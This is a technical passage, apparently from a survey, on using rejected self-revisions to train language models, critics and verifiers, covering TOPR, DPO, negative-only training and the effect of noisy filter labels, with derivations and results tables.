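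A negative reward has little effect on a token with probability 0.99, but pushes down at almost full strength on one with probability near zero. This does little harm on text the model has just generated, because the model rarely produces such unlikely tokens and so they are rarely penalized. The last column accounts for this rarity.

### Why stored rejections break the model

Filtered revisions are stored text. The model wrote them before training began, and the developer reuses them as the model changes. If accepted revisions get a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, the updates on a given prompt maximise

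$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y\ \text{accepted}} \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{rejected}} \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first sum has a maximum, which the model reaches by matching the accepted revisions, but the second part has none. Cutting a rejected text's probability from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-200}$ improves $J$ by the same amount as cutting it again to $e^{-300}$. A single rejected text is therefore enough to make the objective unbounded, and because the model uses the same parameters for all texts, continually lowering that text's probability also damages the model's predictions for the others.

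Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* by training Llama 3 8B on stored solutions to GSM8K problems with rewards of +1 and −1. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions contained no answer. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes the same warning sign in GRPO with old data. Before training collapses, stored low-reward answers have already become far less likely than when the model wrote them.

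Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, worked out where the naive update leads in a simplified setting with a fixed prompt. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the total weights on accepted and rejected examples, and let $f_+(y)$ and $f_-(y)$ be the shares of each pile that consist of answer $y$. If a stable end point exists, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{P f_+(y) - Q f_-(y)}{P - Q}.$$

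Suppose that in the thousand-revision example, with 560 acceptances and 440 rejections, one kind of answer makes up 10% of the accepted revisions and 5% of the rejected ones. Hard filtering would teach the model to give that answer 10% of the time, while the formula gives $(56 - 22)/120$, or about 28%. If the two shares are swapped, the formula gives a negative probability. No model can reach that, so training has no stable end point and keeps pushing the answer's probability down. The same is true of any answer that appears only among the rejected revisions. If rejections outnumber acceptances overall, as on the hard prompts where the filter accepts 26%, there is no stable end point whatever the shares are.

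Giving negatives some weight can still help. In a small simulated task, Huo and colleagues gradually increased the weight on negatives. Reward on new cases first rose above the level reached with positives alone, then fell, and training collapsed at the largest weights. Removing only the negatives that were already far from the model's behaviour prevented the collapse, while removing only the nearby ones mostly didn't. However, they designed the task so that moving away from the failures led towards the best action. The experiment therefore shows that a useful range of weights can exist, but not that one exists for text.

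### Letting the push fade

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats the two piles differently. Accepted answers get the ordinary supervised update. Each rejected answer gets a reversed update, scaled by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, with a cap of 1:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; (1-A)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

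A rejected answer starts with a ratio of 1, so its gradient is not scaled down. The scaling factor falls to 0.37 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by one nat, and to 0.05 after three nats. DPO's weight falls much more slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still about a tenth of its starting value after the rejected answer has lost 30 nats, if the preferred answer's log-probability hasn't changed.

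Below the cap, the ratio makes the average update from a stored answer the same as it would be if the model were still generating its own training data. Reducing the answer's probability to zero now improves the objective by only a fixed amount. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the whole objective is bounded, and that giving the ratio any minimum above zero makes it unbounded again.

The ratio is left off accepted answers because a correct answer that the model rarely gives would have a small ratio and so a small update, although it is the answer the model most needs to learn. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, uses the ratio differently. With its usual settings, it ignores a rejected answer once the ratio falls below 0.8, which is a drop of less than a quarter of a nat in log-probability.

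Negative preference optimization, a method for making models forget private or harmful text, uses no accepted examples. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, it similarly reduces the weight on a text that has become much less likely than it was under the reference model.

In self-revision, the model writes each revision after reading a draft and a critique, but training changes how it answers without them. A revision may be far less likely as a direct answer than it was as a revision. The ratio is then close to zero from the start, and the rejection has almost no effect. A developer could instead divide by the reference model's probability of giving the revision as a direct answer, so that every ratio starts at 1, but this is untested. Le Roux and colleagues trained only on direct answers from the model itself, and they expect numerical difficulties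 with text from other sources.

### Balancing acceptances and rejections

Subtracting a baseline $c$ from the rewards changes how much each pile counts. Accepted answers now have a weight of $1-c$ and rejected ones a weight of $1+c$. If a fraction $p$ of the data is accepted, the effective share of positives is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,p}{(1-c)\,p + (1+c)\,(1-p)}.$$

If half the data is accepted and $c = 0.8$, accepted answers have a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones 1.8, so accepted answers make up 10% of the total weight. With $c = -1$, rejected answers have no weight, and the method is hard filtering.

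When a model trains on text it has just generated, the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, but on stored text it changes what the model learns. Le Roux and colleagues show that, in the naive update, a negative baseline pulls the model towards $\mu$, the distribution the data came from, and a positive baseline pushes it away.

AsymRE, another method from 2025, lowers the baseline so that positive examples count for more. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this amounts to adding supervised training on all the stored data, including failures. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports average scores of 48.4 for AsymRE and 46.4 for GRPO across seven maths benchmarks, although GRPO scored higher on three (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25).

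TOPR, by contrast, worked best when the balance favored rejections. Its taper probably explains the difference. AsymRE has no taper, so it needs a lot of weight on positive examples to stay stable.

### TOPR on maths problems

Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems and 32 to each of 7,500 MATH problems. A script compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of +1 if they matched and −1 if they didn't. The model then trained once on all the solutions.

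On GSM8K, TOPR clearly beat DPO, and PPO made little progress. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and incorrect ones. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy. Most of the advantage over training on only correct solutions came from questions the model had rarely or never answered correctly.

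Part of this gain came from formatting. Solutions without the phrase "The answer is" counted as wrong, and TOPR was the only method compared that greatly reduced their number. Negative examples are a good way to teach a model to include a required phrase, but this result is weaker evidence that they teach it to reason.

To find the best balance, the researchers built two sets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%, and adjusted the baseline to vary the effective share of positives from 1% to 100%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10–20% with both sets, and fell markedly above 50%. The optimum was about the same on MATH. Choosing the data to reach a given share worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline.

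This led to a sampling method named after *Anna Karenina*, in which every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem. The developer keeps the first correct one and fills the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. Over several rounds of training on GSM8K, the method reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

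The comparison also changes the mix of problems, though. Hard filtering is known to let easy problems dominate the positives, and keeping one correct solution per problem prevents this. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a low share of positives may help because it gives hard questions more weight. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore come from a better mix of problems, which a developer could get without penalising anything.

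The labels also came from exact answer checking, so a rejected solution was nearly always wrong or unfinished. A preference model is far less reliable. To give the thousand revisions an effective share of 15%, $c$ would have to be about 0.76. Each rejection, including rejections of good revisions, would then count seven times as much as each acceptance. The experiments never varied the error rate of the labels, so it is unclear whether 10–20% would still be best with a noisy filter. The optimum would probably give more weight to acceptances.

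Huo and colleagues later compared several of these methods on Countdown puzzles, reusing one fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions throughout. Their own method, DRPO, leaves a negative at full weight until the current model finds it sufficiently unlikely, and then shrinks the weight exponentially. TOPR is a special case. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct:

| Method | Solved on one try (%) | Solved within eight tries (%) | Valid expressions (%) |
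|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.3 | 8.5 | 66.2 |
| AsymRE | 6.8 | 14.4 | 99.5 |
| TOPR (a variant) | 7.5 | 14.4 | 99.1 |
| DRPO | 7.6 | 15.7 | 99.4 |

In the tuning runs, a model trained only on positive examples solved 14.0% of problems within eight tries. DRPO beat that by 1.7 percentage points, AsymRE and TOPR beat it by only 0.4, and DPO fell well short of it. A program generated the wrong solutions here, and the labels were again exact. DPO's low share of valid expressions looks like the degeneration described above.

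### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems using only its wrong answers. It wrote eight fresh solutions per problem as training went on, and the correct ones played no part in the updates. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on one try and within 256 tries:

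| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Wrong answers alone did nearly as well as GRPO on one try. They also kept the variety that lets a model find a solution eventually, which training on correct answers reduced. (AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.)

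The probability taken from a wrong token goes to the other tokens, favouring those the model already considered likely. If the right continuation is the next most likely, the model improves without being trained on it. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe the method as refining a model's existing knowledge, and recommend their weighted version for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. A model whose likely alternatives don't include the right answer would gain much less.

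Others have found negatives-only training less stable. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, tried it on SmolLM3-3B with a different set of maths problems. The model learned quickly and then collapsed. To find out why, they trained separately on the likely and unlikely tokens of the wrong answers, dividing them at the sum of squared probabilities, $\sum_j p_j^2$. Penalising likely tokens made the text increasingly random. Penalising unlikely ones helped at first, but eventually the model wrote confident, repetitive text. Zhu and colleagues argue that negative updates have little effect on tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and the table of pushes above supports this for a token at 0.99 but not for one at 0.6.

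*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce plausible wrong answers. Rejected revisions should often be plausible already, because they began as attempts at a correct revision.

### Replacing the negative update

A penalty on a whole text lowers the probability of its sound steps along with its mistakes, as DPO does. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 reasoning traces with wrong final answers, as if they were good examples. The model came within 5–10% of one trained on the same number of correct traces and far outperformed the standard instruction-tuned version on a competition test. The traces came from an open collection of DeepSeek-R1 output, so much of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model, an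 advantage that training on a model's own failures wouldn't have.

YSS and colleagues dropped negative updates. Their method, WAPO, has the model generate fresh answers, keeps those that score above the average for their prompt, and ignores the rest. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the usual update on a prompt by $1-q$, where $q$ is the model's success rate on that prompt, so a prompt that the model already solves nine times in ten has little influence. This corrects some of hard filtering's bias towards easy prompts.

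Experiments compared WAPO with GRPO and two related methods on four datasets, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. WAPO was stable throughout and usually matched or beat the others, with the largest gains on questions that required several searches. It did worse in some tests on unfamiliar problems. On AIME 2025, for example, GRPO reached 45.1% with Qwen3-4B, while WAPO reached 38.4% (another table in the paper gives 36.4%). These results weaken the case for negative updates when a developer can keep generating new answers. They leave the question open for a fixed set of revisions, where WAPO would have no new successful answers to train on.

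Another option is to train a second model on the failures. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tunes one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on incorrect answers, both with the ordinary supervised loss. To answer a new question, the system picks the option with the highest ratio of probability under the first copy to probability under the second. It did significantly better than the first copy alone. Neither copy's loss can fall without limit, because each is trained only to raise the probability of its examples. However, the method requires running a second model at the time of use, and it can only choose among existing answers, so with revisions it would work as a filter.

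## Using rejected revisions to train the critic and the verifier

Rejected revisions can also train the critic, which criticises drafts, and the verifier, which judges the revisions. A verifier needs them more than an answering model does, because it can't learn to recognise bad answers if it is trained only on good ones. A critic can learn from them because a failed revision is evidence about the critique that guided it.

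### Scoring a critique by its revisions

A contrastive critique pair consists of two critiques of one draft, one marked as better than the other. The marking can come from the revisions:

1. Sample two or more critiques of the draft.
2. Write several revisions under each critique.
3. Run every revision through the filter.
4. Mark the critique whose revisions pass more often as the better one.

In the wifi example, the critic might write two critiques of the draft, one saying that it names an app for breaking into the network and the other that its tone is too casual. Suppose the model writes eight revisions under each critique, and the filter accepts six under the first and two under the second. DPO can then train the critic to prefer the first critique to the second, just as it trains an answering model on a pair of answers. The eight rejected revisions affect this training only through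 the counts, so the critic doesn't learn to imitate or avoid their wording. Each revision rejected by mistake lowers that critique's acceptance rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Writing one revision per critique would take much less compute, but a single outcome is a weak label because the model may carry out a good critique badly, or ignore a useless one and write a good revision anyway. If revisions pass 60% of the time under one critique and 40% under the other, comparing one revision from each gives a tie 48% of the time, and the worse critique wins 31% of the untied comparisons. With eight revisions each, the worse critique wins 17% of the untied comparisons. Even a result of six passes against two isn't conclusive. If the critiques were equally useful and eight of the sixteen revisions passed, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 13% of the time.

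### Critics trained on outcomes

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, introduced Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which scores each critique by the revisions it leads to. For each of 8,000 drafts, a critic wrote four critiques, and the model that had written the draft produced five revisions from each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the draft twice, once in each order. A critique's utility $u(c)$ is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half.

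They trained the critic on these scores directly instead of turning them into pairs. Let $q_\phi$ be the critic in training and $q_0$ its frozen starting copy. The loss for a critique $c$ of draft $y_0$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{q_\phi(c \mid x, y_0)}{q_0(c \mid x, y_0)} - \frac{u(c)}{\beta} + \log Z\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{u/\beta}$ over the critiques of that draft. The target is the same exponential weighting that RWR uses, but the critic can also learn to make a critique less likely. In the six-against-two example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the better critique should gain 0.38 nats and the worse one should lose 0.62. If the worse one falls further than that, the loss pushes it back up, so it can't run away as a plain negative reward can.

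For comparison, Yu and colleagues had the same judge choose between critiques by reading them, without looking at any revisions, and trained critics on those choices with DPO. They then tested each critic on new prompts. The table gives the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the draft, again counting ties as half:

| Critic | Untrained | DPO on judged critiques | Trained on outcomes |
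|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Revising with no critique scored 72.6, higher than revising with three of the five untrained critics. Outcome training also helped on questions with known answers. On MATH, first drafts were right 17.1% of the time. Revisions guided by the Llama 3 critic were right 25.4% of the time before training, 21.9% after DPO and 32.3% after outcome training.

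This comparison changes the loss as well as the labels, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The outcome method also used far more judgments per critique, though Yu and colleagues found that it still beat DPO with two critiques per draft and one revision per critique.

In a human evaluation on 200 responses, people's opinions of critiques were a poor guide to the revisions. The table gives the outcome-trained Llama 3 critic's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses:

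| Compared with | Critiques | Resulting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| The same model after DPO on judged critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +50.5 | +19.5 |

People liked the DPO critic's critiques nearly as much as the outcome-trained critic's, but the DPO critic led to revisions no better than those from the other two critics. Its critiques were often thorough but vague about what to change.

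Other researchers have labelled critiques with less work. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) ranks a stronger model's critique above a weaker model's. *RbtAct* (2026) trains a model to write peer-review comments, and ranks comments that led a paper's authors to act above ones they defended against or deflected. This is close to scoring a critique by the revisions it leads to, except that human authors do the revising.

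If no critique could have helped the model solve a problem, penalising the critic for the failed revision teaches it little. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore gives only a weak penalty when a wrong answer stays wrong, and a strong one when a right answer becomes wrong. *ProCrit* (2026) treats feedback that produces no visible improvement as neutral.

### Right verdicts and useful explanations

A developer can also label a critique by whether its verdict on the draft is correct, which requires no revisions. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that checks another model's actions on a phone. The checking model is given the screen before and after an action, explains whether the action worked and helped with the task, and ends with yes or no. GPT-5.2 labelled 880 of these screen transitions, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

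They sampled five responses to each transition to make preference pairs. Each pair had a winner with the correct verdict and a loser with the wrong one, with at most two losers per transition. This gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 transitions supplied none, presumably in most cases because all five responses reached the same verdict.

The final model judged 82.2% of 1,082 new transitions correctly, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model and 80.9% after the first stage of supervised training. The last stage combined DPO with reinforcement learning, so the pairs account for only part of the improvement. Advice from the final model raised the share of tasks a phone-operating model completed from 29% to 46%.

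Guo and colleagues warn that correct verdicts don't guarantee correct explanations. When a yes-or-no verdict is right by luck, DPO still makes the whole response more likely, including any faulty reasoning. The phone-operating model receives part of the explanation as advice.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a critic can judge solutions well without helping much to improve them. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 solutions from 51.8% to 80.6%. But revising the solutions with its critiques raised their accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to fix it.

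They then used reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct verdict. In the last 300 steps, a critic that correctly rejected a wrong solution also earned the share of eight revisions that reached the right answer. A control run continued with the verdict reward alone:

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
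| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The verdict reward added about five to seven points, and rewarding successful revisions as well added another one to two. Better verdicts helped directly because the model revised only the solutions that the critic rejected. On a stronger reasoning model, adding the revision reward had no consistent effect. Scoring by outcomes therefore looks worthwhile, but this experiment gives a much smaller estimate of its value than RCO's.

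### Training a verifier on both piles

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used correct solutions to train a generator and both correct and incorrect ones to train a separate verifier. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem, checked them against known answers or test programs, and added the correct ones to the generator's training set. They trained the verifier with DPO on pairs of solutions, with the correct one as the preferred response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. They repeated the process for three rounds, so the later mistakes came from a better generator.

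At test time, the generator writes many candidates and the system picks the one the verifier gives the highest probability. With Llama 2 models and 64 candidates to choose from, accuracy was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. Some of the earlier methods also chose among 64, so extra sampling doesn't explain the whole gain.

The same DPO training that improved the verifier's choices soon made it worse at writing solutions. Likelihood displacement could explain this. A verifier only has to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, so it can work well even if both become much less likely, but a generator trained on the same pairs would write worse solutions. Keeping the two models separate therefore lets a developer use rejected answers without the main risk of DPO.

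Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier as a filter during training. They sampled 64 solutions for each programming problem and kept the eight correct ones that the verifier ranked highest. This brought no substantial gain, perhaps because the test programs had already removed the wrong solutions.

A ranking doesn't tell a model how to repair an answer. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier that also writes feedback. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when shown a correct solution to compare. They used this as a source of training data. Given a problem $x$ and an attempt $y$, the verifier $V_\theta$ learns to match a copy of itself, $V^\star$, that also sees the reference solution $y^\star$:

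$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\Vert\, V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions over responses. The student practises on text it generates itself, and a further reward encourages correct verdicts. A failed attempt is only an input here. The verifier learns to comment on it, and nothing in the loss makes the attempt itself more or less likely.

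They tested Qwen3-8B on maths problems that it usually failed, with up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 tries, accuracy reached 5.5%, about double that with the untrained verifier. On the hardest science questions, accuracy rose from 1.5% without verification to 21.0%.

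Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, unlike in Tang and colleagues' experiment. These problems were harder for the model, so it may have gained little from knowing that an answer was wrong. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts and varied only the comments. Comments from the untrained model added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

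They also trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding it when its final revision was correct. Its first-attempt accuracy without a verifier rose from 23.7% to 31.2% across the two groups of maths problems. When the generator checked its own work during training instead of using the trained verifier, it reached 29.8%, so most of the gain came from practice at revising. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when the generator scored 43.3% with it and 39.4% when checking its own work.

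### Training the reviser

Rejected revisions can also teach a model when to leave a draft alone. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025) trained a reviser $\pi_\dagger(y' \mid y, x)$, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and writes an improved answer $y'$. They argue that a model fine-tuned only on corrected answers can learn to predict the correction from the prompt and ignore the draft.

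Their loss uses each preference pair twice. Let $M(y)$ measure how far training has shifted the reviser towards the winner and away from the loser when it reads $y$:

$$M(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\dagger(y_w \mid y, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid y, x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\dagger(y_l \mid y, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid y, x)}.$$

The loss for a pair is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta M(y_l)\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta M(y_w)\right)^2.$$

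The first term trains the reviser to turn the loser into the winner instead of repeating the loser. The second trains it to leave the winner unchanged instead of turning it into the loser. If a revision made a good draft worse, the draft is the winner, so the second term discourages that revision. Both terms reach their minimum at $M = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, so widening the gap further doesn't lower the loss.

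The method also trains the model's direct answers so that even the best reviser can improve them as little as possible. Choi and colleagues trained on summaries of online posts and tested on news articles, with an AI judge comparing the results with human-written summaries. Before any revision, their model's win rate was 10.5 points higher than DPO's. After five revisions it was 90%, 15.2 points higher than DPO's, so about two-thirds of the advantage was already present in the first answer. The theory assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, but a revision depends on its draft.

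Chain of Hindsight, a method from 2023, puts good and bad attempts in one training text, each with written feedback on its quality, and trains the model on it with the ordinary next-token loss. After training, the user asks for a good answer. In self-revision, the text could contain a draft, a failed revision, a comment on what went wrong and an accepted revision. The model would then learn to write the accepted revision with the failed one in its context. But unless the developer excludes the failed revision from the loss, the model would also learn to write that.

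### Whether a verifier can outdo its filter

A verifier trained on a filter's verdicts can be more accurate than the filter if the filter's mistakes are random, because each of the verifier's judgments draws on many verdicts instead of one. In the thousand-revision example, the filter accepts 80% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones, so it misjudges 200. A verifier that learned these acceptance rates could classify a revision as good whenever its predicted chance of acceptance was above 50%, and get all 1,000 right. That is an ideal case, in which the verifier has enough examples and can tell good revisions from bad ones by their text.

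A preference model gives the same text the same score every time. Its mistakes depend on what the text contains, so a verifier that predicts its verdicts well will also learn many of those mistakes.

Hosseini et al. and Wu and Raghunathan avoided this problem by using known answers. Their verifiers didn't become more accurate than the answer key, but they learned to judge problems without a key, which the original filter couldn't do.

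A critic can also learn skills that its filter lacks. Yu and colleagues repeated the training of their Llama 3 critic with different judges as the filter. The least accurate judge produced the worst critic, but with each of the others, revisions beat their drafts 82–84% of the time. One of these better judges was the untrained Llama 3 model, which could compare two answers well enough to provide the labels even though its own critiques were much less useful than the trained critic's. The extra information came from trying each critique and seeing what revisions it produced.

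## What random filter errors do to each method

When a filter is wrong one time in five, some training methods are wrong much less often than others, because they draw different conclusions from the same verdicts. The thousand-revision example shows the size of the difference. It assumes that a good revision is one that improves on its draft, and that the filter's mistakes are independent of each other and of the text. As before, the filter accepts 80% of the 600 good revisions and 20% of the 400 bad ones.

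| Method | What the training assumes | How often that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filtering | Accepted revisions are good | 14% |
| DPO, accepted revision over draft | The revision is better | 14% |
| DPO, draft over rejected revision | The draft is better | 27% |
| KTO, unlikelihood, negative reward | Rejected revisions are bad | 27% |
| DPO, accepted revision over rejected sibling | The accepted one is better | 4% reversed, 34% equal |

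In conditional training, 14% of the "good" labels and 27% of the "bad" labels are wrong. Reward-weighted regression with scores of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$ puts 20% of its weight on bad revisions.

A penalty can still work with an error rate of 27% if it isn't too strong. Suppose each rejection counts $w$ times as much as each acceptance. A good revision then gets an average push of $0.8 - 0.2w$, and a bad one gets $0.2 - 0.8w$. The push on good revisions is upward only if $w$ is below 4, or in general below $s/(1-s)$ for a filter that accepts a fraction $s$ of good revisions. The balance that worked best with exact answer checking would make $w$ about 7 here. Training would then push good revisions down on average, at least until a taper like TOPR's took effect. Bad revisions would fall further, but much of the lost probability could go to text that the filter never assessed.

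### Why a reversed sibling pair takes two mistakes

Sibling pairs have the lowest rate of reversed labels in the table. Take two revisions of one draft, one good and one bad, and let $s$ and $f$ be the filter's acceptance rates for good and bad revisions. The filter orders the pair correctly if it accepts the good one and rejects the bad one, which has probability $s(1-f) = 0.64$. It reverses the pair only if it rejects the good one and also accepts the bad one, which has probability $f(1-s) = 0.04$. Otherwise both get the same verdict and there is no pair to train on. The odds of a reversal are therefore

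$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s(1-f)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{16},$$

so one in 17 of the unequal pairs has the wrong order.

The share of revisions that are good doesn't appear in this formula, because every unequal pair contains exactly one good revision and one bad one. That share does affect how many pairs are equal, and it has a large effect on the accepted and rejected piles:

| Share of revisions that are good | 10% | 60% | 90% |
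|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted revisions that are bad | 69% | 14% | 3% |
| Rejected revisions that are good | 3% | 27% | 69% |
| Sibling pairs in the right order | 30% | 62% | 30% |
| Sibling pairs reversed | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sibling pairs equal in quality | 68% | 34% | 68% |

When 90% of revisions are good, a developer who treats rejected revisions as bad examples is wrong about most of them. Sibling pairs from the same model become less informative, but few are misleading. This difference matters because the share of good revisions varies between prompts, and developers usually don't know it.

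DPO raises the probability of one answer in a pair and lowers that of the other, even when both are equally good. When the filter's mistakes are random, either answer could have been labeled the winner, so these updates have no consistent direction and partly cancel out. They still take up training time and can cause likelihood displacement.

Sibling pairs are also scarce. If the thousand revisions come from 500 drafts, with two revisions each, about 250 drafts get one acceptance and one rejection. The accepted revision is better in about 150 of those pairs and worse in 10, and the two are equal in the rest. Hard filtering would get 560 examples from the same text.

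The advantage also depends on a reasonably accurate filter. If the filter is right 90% of the time on good and bad revisions alike, about 1% of unequal pairs are reversed. At 70% accuracy, 16% are reversed, and at 60%, 31% are, which is not much better than the filter's own 40% error rate.

### When siblings share a mistake

Two revisions of the same draft also share a prompt, so the filter's mistakes on them may be correlated. For example, the filter might be more lenient on some prompts than on others. This does no harm if the leniency on a given prompt multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor for good and bad revisions. The reversal formula divides the odds of accepting a bad revision by the odds of accepting a good one, so the factor cancels.

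The problem is much worse if the filter applies the standard backwards on some prompts. For example, if the answer key for a maths problem is wrong, a verifier rejects correct solutions and accepts any that reach the same wrong answer, so a single fault causes both of the errors required for a reversal.

Suppose the filter is backwards on 10% of prompts and makes independent mistakes on 11% of revisions elsewhere. It is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but about 14% of unequal sibling pairs are reversed, up from 6%. If all of its mistakes came from backwards prompts, 20% would be reversed, and comparing siblings would give no protection. A developer can roughly gauge this risk by checking by hand whether mistakes cluster on particular prompts.

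### How wrong labels shrink the margin

A minority of reversed pairs doesn't normally teach a model the wrong preference, but it does weaken the right one. Let $m$ be DPO's margin in favour of the answer that is truly better, and suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped. Correctly labelled pairs push the margin up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, which fades as the margin grows. Flipped pairs push it down with weight $\sigma(m)$, which gets stronger. The two balance when

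$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With no flips, the margin could grow indefinitely. With 20% flipped it settles at 1.39, and with 40% flipped at 0.41.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a more general version, for cases where even accurate readers would sometimes disagree. If accurate labels would favour an answer with probability $\eta$, the noisy ones favour it with probability

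$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

and DPO's best margin falls from $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. An answer that should win 95% of comparisons has a clean margin of 2.94. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces it to 1.21. The sign stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

This calculation assumes that the model sees enough similar pairs for the errors to average out. In practice each pair has one label, and a large model can memorise it even if it is wrong, so repeated passes over noisy pairs are risky. DPO's weighting makes memorising wrong labels more likely, because once the model has reached a margin of 3 in the right direction, a flipped pair gets 20 times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

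### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, there is a way to remove its effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted a correction from earlier work on noisy classification. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the two answers swapped. The aim is to find constants $a$ and $b$ such that the loss $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$, applied to noisy labels, equals the clean loss on average:

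$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[a\,\ell(-m) + b\,\ell(m)\big] = \ell(m).$$

For this to hold at every margin, the coefficients of $\ell(m)$ must sum to one and those of $\ell(-m)$ to zero:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b = 0.$$

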